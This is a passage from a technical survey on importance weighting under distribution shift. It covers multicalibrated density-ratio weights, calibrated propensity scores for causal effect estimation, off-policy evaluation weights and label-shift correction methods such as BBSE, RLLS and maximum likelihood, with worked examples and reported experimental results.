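A separate experiment suggests that the weights were less accurate than the calibration check implied. Grover and colleagues used 10,000 PixelCNN++ images to estimate the averages of 2,048 image features. The average bias was 0.033 without weights, 0.136 with the raw weights, and 0.024 when they divided the weights by their sum. The average raw weight must therefore have been far from 1. Calibrated weights average 1 when there is overlap, so either the classifier was miscalibrated at some scores or the generator almost never produced some kinds of real image.

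Flattening had mixed results in the same experiment. For SNGAN, $\alpha = 0.25$ gave the lowest mean squared error, 0.0011, compared with 0.0026 without weights. For PixelCNN++, flattened weights did worse than no weights at every $\alpha$ tried between 0 and 1. One reason is that the flattened weights were not divided by their sum. Raising weights that average 1 to a power between 0 and 1 lowers their average, which shrinks every estimate towards zero.

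### Weights that are right for many groups

The age-based weights in the smoking example were calibrated overall but wrong for both smokers and non-smokers. Correct weights for every input would avoid this error, but Gopalan and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can compute them in general.

Suppose the source is uniform over 256-bit strings, and the target is either the same distribution or the output of a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256. Every weight is 1 if the distributions are the same, but if the target comes from the generator, each string it can produce has a weight of about $2^{128}$, because it produces only a tiny fraction of all strings. No efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart from samples. With equal numbers of source and target samples, a classifier that always outputs 0.5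 is calibrated in both cases.

They therefore ask for weights that are right on average for many groups at once. The groups form a collection $\mathcal C$ that the user chooses, such as all groups defined by a few medical conditions. The inputs are divided into cells, and each cell $S$ gets one weight, its target share divided by its source share. The division is multicalibrated if, for every group $C$ in the collection and every cell $S$,

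$$E_s[w(X) \mid X \in C\cap S] \approx \hat w(S).$$

Gopalan and colleagues adapted this condition from fairness research, where it applies to predictors of labels. Ordinary calibration is the special case where the only group is the whole population and the cells are the levels of the score.

An equivalent condition that is easier to check is that, within each cell, every group makes up nearly the same share of the source as of the target. The age-based weights fail this condition because smokers are 50% of the older source patients and 75% of the older target patients. Splitting the older cell by smoking corrects the weights and removes the 8-point error in the pneumonia rate. More generally, the covariance within a cell disappears if the quantity of interest varies there only with membership in one of the groups.

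A weaker condition, multi-accuracy, requires the average weight to be right in each group but not in each cell within the group. A standard method that chooses the least committal multi-accurate weights can still produce misleading ones. Gopalan and colleagues require the average estimated weight over a group's target members to lie between two limits. The lower limit is the group's target share divided by its source share, so groups that have become more common get large weights. The upper limit is the average true weight of the same members, which prevents exaggerated weights. They prove that multicalibrated weights approximately satisfy both limits, while multi-accurate weights can violate either one by an arbitrarily large factor.

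For older smokers, both limits equal 2.4 because everyone in the group has that true weight. The age-based weight of 1.6 is below the limits and would understate how much more common this group has become. For older non-smokers, both limits equal 0.8, so the age-based weight of 1.6 is twice what it should be.

The algorithm starts with a single cell. It repeatedly trains a simple classifier to find a group that, within some cell, is more or less common in the target than in the source, then splits the cell along that group. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar weights. It sets aside regions that are very rare in one of the two samples, since it cannot estimate their weights reliably. The number of cells does not depend on the number of groups, so the collection of groups can be very large.

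The guarantee depends on the choice of groups. The simple classifier must be able to find any group in the collection on which source and target differ. If smoking is not recorded, or if no group in the collection separates smokers from non-smokers, the 8-point error remains.

### Learning the ratio directly

Instead of learning a probability and converting it, a network can learn the weight itself. The obvious loss is the squared error $\tfrac12 E_s[(v(X)-w(X))^2]$, where $v$ is the network's estimate. It seems to require the unknown true weight, but expanding the square gives

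$$\tfrac12 E_s[v(X)^2] - E_s[w(X)\,v(X)] + \text{constant} = \tfrac12 E_s[v(X)^2] - E_t[v(X)] + \text{constant}.$$

The importance-weighting identity turns the middle term into a mean over the target distribution. We can estimate both remaining means from unlabelled samples, so we can train the network to minimise the squared error without knowing $w$.

Hines and Miles show that the same method works for a family of losses, one for each strictly convex function $F$. The second derivative $F''(t)$ controls how much an error matters when the weight is near $t$. The table gives four of these losses. Its last column shows how much the same absolute error counts at a weight of 10, compared with a weight of 1.

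| Loss | What the network minimises | Importance at 10 relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $\tfrac12 E_s[v^2] - E_t[v]$ | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | $E_s[v] - E_t[\log v]$ | 0.1 |
| Log loss of a domain classifier | $E_s[\log(1+v)] + E_t[\log(1+1/v)]$ | 0.018 |
| Itakura–Saito | $E_s[\log v] + E_t[1/v]$ | 0.01 |

The domain classifier is thus a member of the family. Substituting $c = v/(1+v)$ into its row gives the usual log loss with equal samples. The other losses also become proper scoring rules for the classifier's probability, so the losses differ mainly in which errors they penalise most. Large weights cause most of the trouble, and least squares penalises errors in them much more than log loss does. A few inputs with large weights can then dominate the training, and the network may fit their noise.

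Hines and Miles found roughly this in simulations. They trained each method on 2,000 cases with 20 background variables. They then weighted the treated people to represent everyone and estimated an average outcome whose true value was 1. The table shows how far the estimate was from the one obtained with the true weights, and the root mean squared error of the weights, both as medians over 100 simulated datasets.

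| Loss | Error of estimate, neural network | Error of estimate, boosted trees | Error of weights, neural network | Error of weights, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.078 | 0.244 | 0.674 | 0.617 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.045 | 0.188 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
| Log loss | 0.039 | 0.121 | 0.592 | 0.539 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.578 | 0.568 |

Least squares did worst in every column, even on squared error, which it is meant to minimise. Ordinary log loss was close to the best for neural networks and gave the most accurate weights for boosted trees. In another task, where nearly all the true weights were between 0.8 and 1.2, the choice of loss made no clear difference. Hines and Miles recommend log loss or Itakura–Saito when large weights are likely, as they are when source and target overlap poorly.

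These results give little reason to replace the domain classifier with a direct loss. They also don't show how much recalibration would help, because none of the compared methods included it. An engineer could add it to any of them. With equal numbers of source and target samples, an estimated weight $v$ corresponds to the probability $v/(1+v)$, which the engineer can recalibrate on held-out source and target inputs and then convert back into a weight.

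## Calibrated treatment probabilities as weights

### Treatment groups as a distribution shift

Researchers often have to estimate a drug's effect from the records of patients whose doctors decided whether to prescribe it. Treated patients then differ from untreated ones, and a plain comparison mixes the drug's effect with those differences, a problem known as confounding. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Without the drug, 40% of severe and 80% of mild patients recover. The drug raises both recovery rates by 10 percentage points. Yet 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones, so the drug seems harmful.

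This is a case of covariate shift. The source is the treated patients, of whom 80% are severe, and the target is all patients, of whom 50% are. Let $e(x) = P(T=1\mid x)$ be the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ gets the treatment, which statisticians call the propensity score. By Bayes' rule, the importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid T=1)} = \frac{P(T=1)}{e(x)}.$$

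The usual formula leaves out the constant $P(T=1)$ and gives each treated patient the weight $1/e(x)$. Untreated patients get $1/(1-e(x))$. With a model $Q$ in place of the unknown $e$, the estimated average effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{t_i\,y_i}{Q(x_i)} - \frac{(1-t_i)\,y_i}{1-Q(x_i)}\right).$$

Of 1,000 patients in the example, 400 are severe and treated. With a weight of 1.25 each, they stand for all 500 severe patients. The 100 treated mild patients have a weight of 5 each and stand for all 500 mild patients. The weighted estimate is then 10 points, which is correct.

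The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment (the overlap condition).

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

*Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) proves that for any miscalibrated model of treatment probability, there is some outcome for which the estimated treatment effect is wrong, even with unlimited data. In the paper's simplest case, $x$ is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half, and the outcome is 1 only for treated people with $x=1$, so the true average effect is 0.5. If people with $x=1$ have a true treatment probability of 0.1 but the model outputs 0.02, those treated get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 instead of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated effect is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5, although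 no effect on a yes-or-no outcome can exceed 1.

The general proof uses a score $q$ at which the true treatment frequency is not $q$, and an outcome that is nonzero only for treated people with that score. The estimate is then off by a factor of the true frequency divided by $q$. This is a worst case, since a miscalibrated model causes no error if the outcome is 0 wherever the model is wrong. A doubly robust estimate, which uses the weights only to correct a separate outcome model's errors, needs calibration only where that model is inaccurate.

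### A limit on extreme weights

Calibration also rules out weights that are larger than any correct weight. Suppose that $e(x) \ge \delta$ for everyone. If $Q$ is calibrated and outputs $q$ for some people, then

$$q = P(T=1 \mid Q(X)=q) = E[e(X)\mid Q(X)=q] \ge \delta,$$

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. No treated person's weight can therefore exceed $1/\delta$. If the smallest true probability is 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10, and an output of 0.02 already proves that the model is miscalibrated. The result gives no protection when the true probabilities are themselves tiny.

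It also requires calibration at every score, and the usual measures barely register a violation at a rare one. Suppose a model outputs 0.001 for 1% of people whose true probability is 0.1. This adds only 0.001 to the ECE. But the treated people in this group get a weight of 1,000 instead of 10, so 1% of the population counts as much as the whole population should. van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, therefore measure the relative error instead:

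$$E\left[\left(\frac{\gamma(X)}{Q(X)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma(X)$ is the true treatment frequency among people with the same score. The 1% group adds 0.01 × 99², or about 98, to this chi-squared calibration error.

### The error bound and what recalibration does to it

A similar quantity bounds the error of the estimated effect. With unlimited data, the weighted mean outcome of the treated is $E[m(X)\,e(X)/Q(X)]$, where $m(x)$ is the mean outcome under treatment, and the correct value is $E[m(X)]$. If no outcome is larger than $K$ in absolute value, the error is at most

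$$K\,E\left|1-\frac{e(X)}{Q(X)}\right|.$$

Deshpande and Kuleshov derive a bound of this kind and write the absolute value as the square root of a chi-squared loss, $(1-e/Q)^2$. In their two-group example, $e/Q$ is 5 for half the people. If the model is right about the other half, the bound is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which equals the gap between 2.5 and 0.5. An underestimate raises the bound far more than an equally large overestimate. If the model had output 0.18 instead of 0.02, the bound would have been 0.22.

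They also state that recalibration always improves this bound, but their proof has a gap. They train the recalibration map on the loss $|1-T/Q|$ and treat this loss as a proper scoring rule. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is $p/Q + 1 - 2p$, which is lowest at $Q=1$ whatever $p$ is, whereas a proper scoring rule would be lowest at $Q=p$.

Log loss avoids this problem, but recalibrating with it can make the bound worse. Suppose two equally common groups both have a score of 0.5, and their true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. Recalibration replaces the score with the average true probability, 0.3, which raises the mean of $|1-e/Q|$ from 0.40 to 0.67. Recalibration does ensure that $e/Q$ averages 1 at each score, so the bound falls to zero if everyone with the same score has the same true probability.

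### The algorithm and its results

The method of Deshpande and Kuleshov adds one step to ordinary propensity weighting:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model $Q$ on the training set to predict who gets the treatment.
3. Fit a recalibration map $R$ on the calibration set, using the model's outputs and the actual treatments.
4. Compute the weights from $R(Q(x))$ instead of $Q(x)$.

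With cross-validation, every record can be used both to train the model and to fit the calibration map, because each person's score can come from a model trained on other people. One recommendation is to fit the map with logistic regression rather than isotonic regression when there are fewer than about 1,000 calibration cases, because isotonic regression overfits small samples.

Their main experiment simulates a drug that shortens recovery. The effect is the mean recovery time with the drug divided by the mean without it, with a true value of 0.368. The four simulations differ in how age, sex and severity determine treatment. All of them use logistic regression to estimate the propensity scores. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten runs, with standard errors in brackets.

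| Simulation | No weights | Plain propensity scores | Calibrated | Trimmed | Stabilised | Covariate balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.498 (0.003) | 0.348 (0.035) | 0.107 (0.029) | 0.481 (0.004) | 0.422 (0.016) | 0.509 (0.003) |
| B | 0.223 (0.003) | 0.211 (0.002) | 0.195 (0.002) | 0.210 (0.002) | 0.210 (0.002) | 0.190 (0.002) |
| C | 0.279 (0.004) | 0.164 (0.002) | 0.148 (0.001) | 0.153 (0.002) | 0.158 (0.003) | 0.169 (0.007) |
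| D | 0.280 (0.006) | 0.075 (0.004) | 0.048 (0.010) | 0.074 (0.004) | 0.078 (0.005) | 0.092 (0.013) |

Calibration reduced the error in all four simulations, by more than two-thirds in A but by only 8% in B. These results only weakly support the theory because none of the simulations has overlap. In A, for example, people of one sex get the drug if and only if they are over 45. Every true treatment probability is 0 or 1, so correct weights do not exist, and even a perfect propensity model would be useless. In a variant of D where treatment followed the rule only 99% of the time, calibration still reduced the average error for all six models tested, from 0.031 to 0.016 for logistic regression.

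Another experiment replaced a yes-or-no covariate with a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 and used a neural network as the propensity model. Recalibration changed the error from 0.107 (standard error 0.029) to 0.095 (0.005), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. There was little room for improvement because the digit is only a noisy indicator of the real confounder. Under the simulation's stated probabilities, even exact propensity scores given the digit would leave an error of about 0.092.

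The largest improvement comes from simulated genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that affect a trait. Shared ancestry confounds these studies because related people have similar genes and similar traits. Deshpande and Kuleshov treat each variant in turn as the treatment and the others as covariates, and measure error as the distance between the vectors of true and estimated effects. With 1,000 variants, recalibration reduced this error from 1,456 (185) to 18.2 (1.7) for Naive Bayes, a fast model that treats the covariates as independent within each treatment group. For logistic regression, it reduced the error from 27.9 (4.7) to 23.6 (3.8). The linear mixed model, a standard method for such studies, had an error of 19.9 (3.6).

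Most of the improvement from calibrating Naive Bayes came from removing error that its uncalibrated weights had added. In a smaller simulation with 100 variants, the error was 16.2 without adjusting for ancestry, 583 with uncalibrated Naive Bayes, and 8.5 with the calibrated version. Since 8.5 is lower than the unadjusted error, the calibrated weights also removed confounding. Calibrated Naive Bayes processed more than twice as many variants per second as logistic regression.

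### Calibrated scores that remove no confounding

In the example of severe and mild patients, doctors treat half of all patients, so a model that outputs 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. Every patient then gets a weight of 2, and the drug still seems to lower recovery by 14 points. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that calibration is enough only if the model also gives different scores to people with different true probabilities of treatment, and they call this a strong condition in practice.

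As with domain classifiers, calibration corrects only the average weight at each score. Weighting then gives the treated people's scores the same distribution as the whole population's, but it balances severity only to the extent that the score reflects severity.

### Trimming, stabilising and balancing

Before recalibration was used, analysts controlled weights by trimming, which drops people with extreme scores, or clipping, which moves those scores to a threshold. Many authors call both "trimming". Both reduce noise but add bias, and the right threshold is hard to know. If an analyst clips the scores in the drug example to between 0.3 and 0.7 and divides the weights by their sum in each group, the estimated effect is −0.5 points instead of +10. Thresholds of 0.001 to 0.01 are more common, and they do less harm when few scores are that extreme.

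Stabilised weights have the constant $P(T=1)$ in the numerator, so the weights of treated people average about 1. Stabilising often doesn't change the estimate. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) weights the products that a retailer tracks so that they represent all products, and it stabilises the weights and clips them at the 95th percentile. It then divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the constant, so of these two adjustments only the clipping affects the estimated inflation rate.

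*Bridging Balancing Weights and Augmentation in Covariate-adjusted Analyses with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) describes covariate balancing, which needs no propensity model. It chooses non-negative weights in each treatment group so that the weighted mean of every covariate equals its mean in the whole sample. In the drug example, requiring a weighted share of 50% severe cases in both groups would solve the problem exactly. The difficulty is choosing what to balance. If only the combination of old age and severe illness matters, balancing age and severity separately may not be enough.

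Balancing can work even when the individual weights are wrong. Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, combine a small randomised trial with a large observational study, using weights that make the observational participants resemble the trial's. They prove that errors in the weights bias their estimate only through one number, the difference between the mean predicted treatment effect in the weighted observational study and in the trial. They adjust the weights from a domain classifier until this difference is zero in the data used for fitting. Like many authors on balancing, they call the result "calibrated", meaning that chosen averages match, not that probabilities match frequencies.

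### Isotonic calibration of the weights

The method of van der Laan and colleagues fits the weight directly, as the non-increasing function $v$ of the score that minimises the sum of $T v^2 - 2v$ over the sample. Apart from constants, this sum is the least-squares loss for density ratios from the previous section, with treated people as the source and everyone as the target.

The solution is one divided by the ordinary isotonic regression of treatment on the score. Within each step, the weight is the number of people divided by the number treated. If 5 of the 40 people in a step are treated, each of the 5 gets a weight of 8, so together they represent all 40. The lowest step may contain no treated people, which would make its weight infinite, so the method caps all weights at the largest one that any treated person receives. Under mild conditions, including overlap, the chi-squared calibration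 error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, regardless of the number of covariates.

They tested the weights in doubly robust estimates, using simulated outcomes for 4,302 infants from a real health study. The table gives the range of results across four settings with poor overlap. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Weights | Bias | Root mean squared error | Coverage |
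|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse scores | 0.17–0.22 | 0.18–0.25 | 18–56% |
| Clipped to 0.01–0.99 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.24–0.30 | 0–21% |
| Weights learned directly | 0.13–0.21 | 0.14–0.24 | 14–81% |
| Platt scaling | 0.09–0.14 | 0.10–0.17 | 32–87% |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.04–0.10 | 0.07–0.22 | 79–95% |

Isotonic calibration had the lowest bias and the best coverage in all four settings. Platt scaling had a lower root mean squared error in two of them because its estimates varied less. When overlap was good, the methods performed similarly, although learning the weights directly was generally best.

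### Which models benefit

*Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on four simulations from earlier papers. Simulation 2 adapts Deshpande and Kuleshov's drug study but makes treatment partly random. The table shows the root mean squared error of the inverse propensity estimate.

| Simulation | Logistic, plain | Logistic, clipped at 1% | Logistic, isotonic | Boosted trees, plain | Boosted trees, clipped at 1% | Boosted trees, isotonic |
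|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.98 | 2.74 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 8.45 | 6.17 | 0.11 |

The large gain for logistic regression in the original drug study disappeared in simulation 2. Recalibration greatly improved boosted trees, which tend to be overconfident, and clipping was not an adequate substitute. Calibrated boosted trees still beat uncalibrated logistic regression only in simulation 4, where their error was 0.11 against 0.15. Calibrated logistic regression had an even lower error in that simulation.

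The error of an estimate also depends on how the data are split for recalibration. In simulation 2, when Klaassen and colleagues set aside separate data for recalibration within each training fold, the error of a doubly robust estimate with logistic regression rose from 0.11 to 0.23. It stayed at 0.11 when they fitted one isotonic map to the cross-validated scores of the whole sample, as van der Laan and colleagues recommend.

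Calibrated propensity scores have since been used in medical research. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) weights cancer patients by their estimated probability of receiving chemotherapy in addition to hormone therapy. After recalibration, its boosted-tree model had an ECE of 0.008 over ten bins, and no bin's error exceeded 0.015. This is good calibration by ordinary standards, but a score of 0.01 where the true probability is 0.02 would be consistent with these figures and would double the weight. Scores this low are plausible here because the model separated the two treatment groups well. A randomly chosen chemotherapy patient had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the other group 92.5% of the time.

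### Weights for sequences of decisions

Off-policy evaluation extends propensity weighting to repeated decisions. It estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under another policy, called the behaviour policy. Each recorded sequence gets the weight

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$. Errors in the factors multiply, as they did in the earlier experiment with simulated robots.

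Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that average errors as small as 0.06 in the behaviour probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50% in a simple navigation task. They then modelled how doctors chose among 25 dose combinations for patients with sepsis. Estimating the probabilities from the most similar past patients gave a mean squared error of 2.48 in one test and 2.04 in another, compared with 4.04 and 4.65 for a neural network. With doubly robust estimates, the two models did equally well.

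Their evidence for calibration is indirect because they compared two different models instead of recalibrating the network. They also judged calibration against the treatments of similar held-out patients, which favours the nearest-neighbour model.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that behaviour probabilities estimated from the records being weighted often work better than the true ones. If an action with probability 0.5 occurs in 60 of 100 cases, using 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the weights corrects for that chance difference. The isotonic weights also make this correction, because they use the treated share observed in each step.

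Giving each pair of state and action a single weight avoids the multiplication. The weight is how often the new policy would reach the pair, with later visits counting less, relative to how often the pair appears in the records. No sample from the new policy exists, so there are no domain labels for recalibration. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) uses a consistency condition instead. Visits to a pair come either from the start of a sequence or from the step before, so one can recompute each weight from the starting states and the weights of the preceding pairs. This update leaves the true weights unchanged. Estimated weights are calibrated if the updated weights average 3 among all pairs with an estimated weight of 3, and likewise for every other value.

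If $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts less, they prove that

$$\text{mean absolute error of the weights} \le \frac{\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}}{1-\gamma},$$

where both errors on the right are root mean squares. The refinement error is what remains after the best possible transformation of the weights. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 100 times the sum of the two errors, so even small ones can matter.

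On recorded runs of simulated robots, isotonic recalibration reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71. Some of this reduction may come from combining models, because the recalibrated version took the median of ten and the original used one. Recalibration reduced the error by about 81% when the original weights had a high effective sample size, but increased it by 17% when the effective sample size was low. It also raised the error of van der Laan and Kallus's own estimator from 0.465 to 1.03, even though it lowered that estimator's calibration error.

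## Label shift: class weights from calibrated predictions

The weights in the last two sections differed from one input to the next. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed, so an example's weight depends only on its class:

$$\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)} = \frac{p_t(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p_s(y)\,p(x\mid y)} = \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)} = w(y).$$

For pictures in ten classes, this leaves ten numbers to estimate instead of a function of the whole picture. The source labels give the class proportions $p_s(y)$. The target has no labels, but we can estimate its proportions $p_t(y)$ using an ordinary classifier trained on the source.

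Suppose half of the source cases are positive, and a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly. It outputs 0.9 when it predicts positive and 0.1 when it predicts negative, so it is calibrated on the source. In the target, only 20% of cases are positive, so the correct class weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives. Among 1,000 target cases, the classifier predicts positive for 180 of the 200 positives and 80 of the 800 negatives, which is 26% of all cases. Without target labels, an engineer can observe this rate of positive predictions but not the true 20% rate used to compute the weights.

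### Inverting the confusion matrix

The count of positive predictions is too high because there are more false positives than missed positives. To correct it, we need the classifier's error rates in the target. Under label shift, these are the same as in the source because the distribution of inputs within each class does not change. If a share $\pi$ of the target is positive, the share predicted positive is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives $\pi = 0.2$. The earlier estimate of 300 pneumonia patients in winter came from the same calculation, with the X-ray shadow as the classifier.

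Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a version for any number of classes, which they call black box shift estimation (BBSE). Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source cases that the classifier puts in class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. This table is the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of target cases that the classifier puts in class $i$. Then

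$$\mu = C\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w = \hat C^{-1}\hat\mu.$$

In the example, the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.26\\0.74\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.05\\0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate converges to the correct weights as both samples grow, provided that label shift holds, the source contains every class that occurs in the target, and the matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or miscalibrated, because the method uses only its measured error rates. But it must distinguish the classes to some extent, because the matrix has no inverse if it treats two of them identically. Epidemiologists used a similar correction in 1966.

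A better classifier makes the estimate less noisy. With 90% accuracy, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions changes the estimated proportion by 1/0.8 = 1.25 points. With 60% accuracy, the same error changes it by 1/0.2 = 5 points. In general, with $n$ labelled source cases, $m$ target inputs and $k$ classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights, with high probability, by a constant times

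$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$. It is 0.4 for the classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.1 for the one with 60%, so the bound is 16 times larger for the weaker classifier.

The same reasoning gives a test for label shift that needs no target labels. When the three conditions hold, the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of predictions have changed, so an engineer can compare the predictions instead. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this test was nearly as powerful as one that used the true labels. As with the winter patients, though, the test cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

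### Shrinking uncertain weights

With small samples, the estimated matrix can be close to non-invertible by chance, and the estimated weights can then be far too large. The weights can also be negative. If the classifier predicts positive for only 9% of the target sample, which is below its false positive rate of 10%, the formula estimates the proportion of positives as −1.25%.

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore estimate the departure from no shift, $\theta = w - 1$, and penalise large values. Their method, RLLS, chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

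$$\|\hat C\theta - \hat b\|_2 + \Delta\,\|\theta\|_2,$$

where $\hat b$ is the difference between the target's and the source's proportions of predictions, and $\Delta$ is a bound on the error in $\hat C$. They penalise the length of $\theta$ instead of its square because the square would shrink large real shifts too much.

They then set $\hat w = 1 + \lambda\hat\theta$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 become 0.7 and 1.3, which corresponds to 35% positives. Their rule of thumb uses the estimate in full if the number of target cases is at least

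$$\frac{1}{\theta_{\max}^2\,(\sigma_{\min} - 1/\sqrt n)^2}$$

and ignores it otherwise. The user sets $\theta_{\max}$, the largest shift to guard against. For a shift as large as the one in the example and 1,000 labelled source cases, the rule requires about 10 target cases with the 90% classifier and about 300 with the 60% classifier. It leaves out logarithmic factors, so the comparison means more than the numbers themselves.

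The error bound for RLLS is smaller than the one for BBSE by a factor of about $k$ and does not require a minimum sample size. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that with few target cases, partial weighting improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weighting and no weighting.

### Maximum likelihood

Matrix inversion uses how often each class is predicted. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the predicted probabilities as well. Write $f_y(x)$ for the classifier's probability of class $y$ and $\pi_y$ for the unknown target proportion. The target inputs are a mixture of the class distributions. If the classifier's probabilities are correct for the source, Bayes' rule gives

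$$p_t(x) = \sum_y \pi_y\,p(x\mid y) = p_s(x)\sum_y \frac{\pi_y}{p_s(y)}\,f_y(x).$$

The factor $p_s(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the most likely proportions are those that maximise

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m \log\sum_y \frac{\pi_y}{p_s(y)}\,f_y(x_i).$$

This avoids having to model the distribution of inputs within each class, which is very difficult for images.

Saerens and colleagues maximise $L$ by expectation-maximisation, a general method for problems with unobserved labels. It starts from the source proportions and alternates between two updates:

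$$\tilde f_y(x_i) = \frac{\frac{\pi_y}{p_s(y)}\,f_y(x_i)}{\sum_j \frac{\pi_j}{p_s(j)}\,f_j(x_i)}, \qquad\qquad \pi_y \leftarrow \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde f_y(x_i).$$

The left-hand formula adapts each prediction to the current estimate of the proportions, and the right-hand formula averages the adapted predictions to get a new estimate. In the example, the first estimate is 50%, so the outputs remain 0.9 and 0.1. Their average over the target is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 30.8%. Adapting the outputs to this proportion changes them to 0.80 and 0.05, whose average is 24.3%. The next estimates are 21.9% and 20.8%, and the sequence converges to 20%.

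The adapted predictions are often what the engineer wants. A calibrated output of 0.9 becomes

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.9}{0.4\times 0.9 + 1.6\times 0.1} = 0.69,$$

which is correct, since 180 of the 260 target cases with this output are positive.

Saerens and colleagues warned that the updates might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, although this never happened in their simulations. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proved that it cannot happen. Each term of $L$ is the logarithm of a linear function of $\pi$ and is therefore concave. A sum of concave functions is concave, so $L$ has no separate lower peaks. It can still have a flat top, for example when the classifier outputs 0.5 for every case. Every value of $\pi$ then gives the same likelihood, so the data cannot determine the proportions.

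In the original experiments, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 simulated cases of each class, then applied it to test sets with different class proportions. When the true proportion was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with maximum likelihood and 18.1% with matrix inversion. Adjusting the predictions with the maximum likelihood estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true proportions. On three medical datasets with 20% positives, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% with maximum likelihood and from 21.5% to 31.3% with matrix inversion.

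These comparisons probably understate how well matrix inversion can work. Saerens and colleagues estimated the confusion matrix on the training data, where a network makes fewer errors than on new cases, so the matrix corrects the predicted class counts too little. BBSE and RLLS estimate the matrix on held-out data instead.

They also proposed a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether to adapt. If the class proportions have not changed, twice the gain in $L$ over the source proportions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. In the running example, 100 target cases would give a value of about 24, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. In their simulations, the test detected every shift in all ten runs and raised no false alarms.

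### What miscalibration does to the estimate

Suppose the classifier makes the same predictions but reports 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood method then assumes an error rate of 1% and solves $0.99\pi + 0.01(1-\pi) = 0.26$, which gives an estimate of 25.5%. Overconfidence makes the correction too small, so the estimate stays close to the raw count of 26%. Underconfidence makes the correction too large, and a classifier that reports 0.8 and 0.2 gives an estimate of 10%.

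More generally, let $\epsilon$ be the true error rate and $c$ the one that the outputs imply. The estimate is then wrong by

$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{(\epsilon - c)(1-2\pi)}{1-2c}.$$

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, derive an equivalent formula for a similar two-class example. The error is proportional both to the miscalibration, $\epsilon - c$, and to the size of the shift. If the target were also 50% positive, miscalibration would cause no error here.

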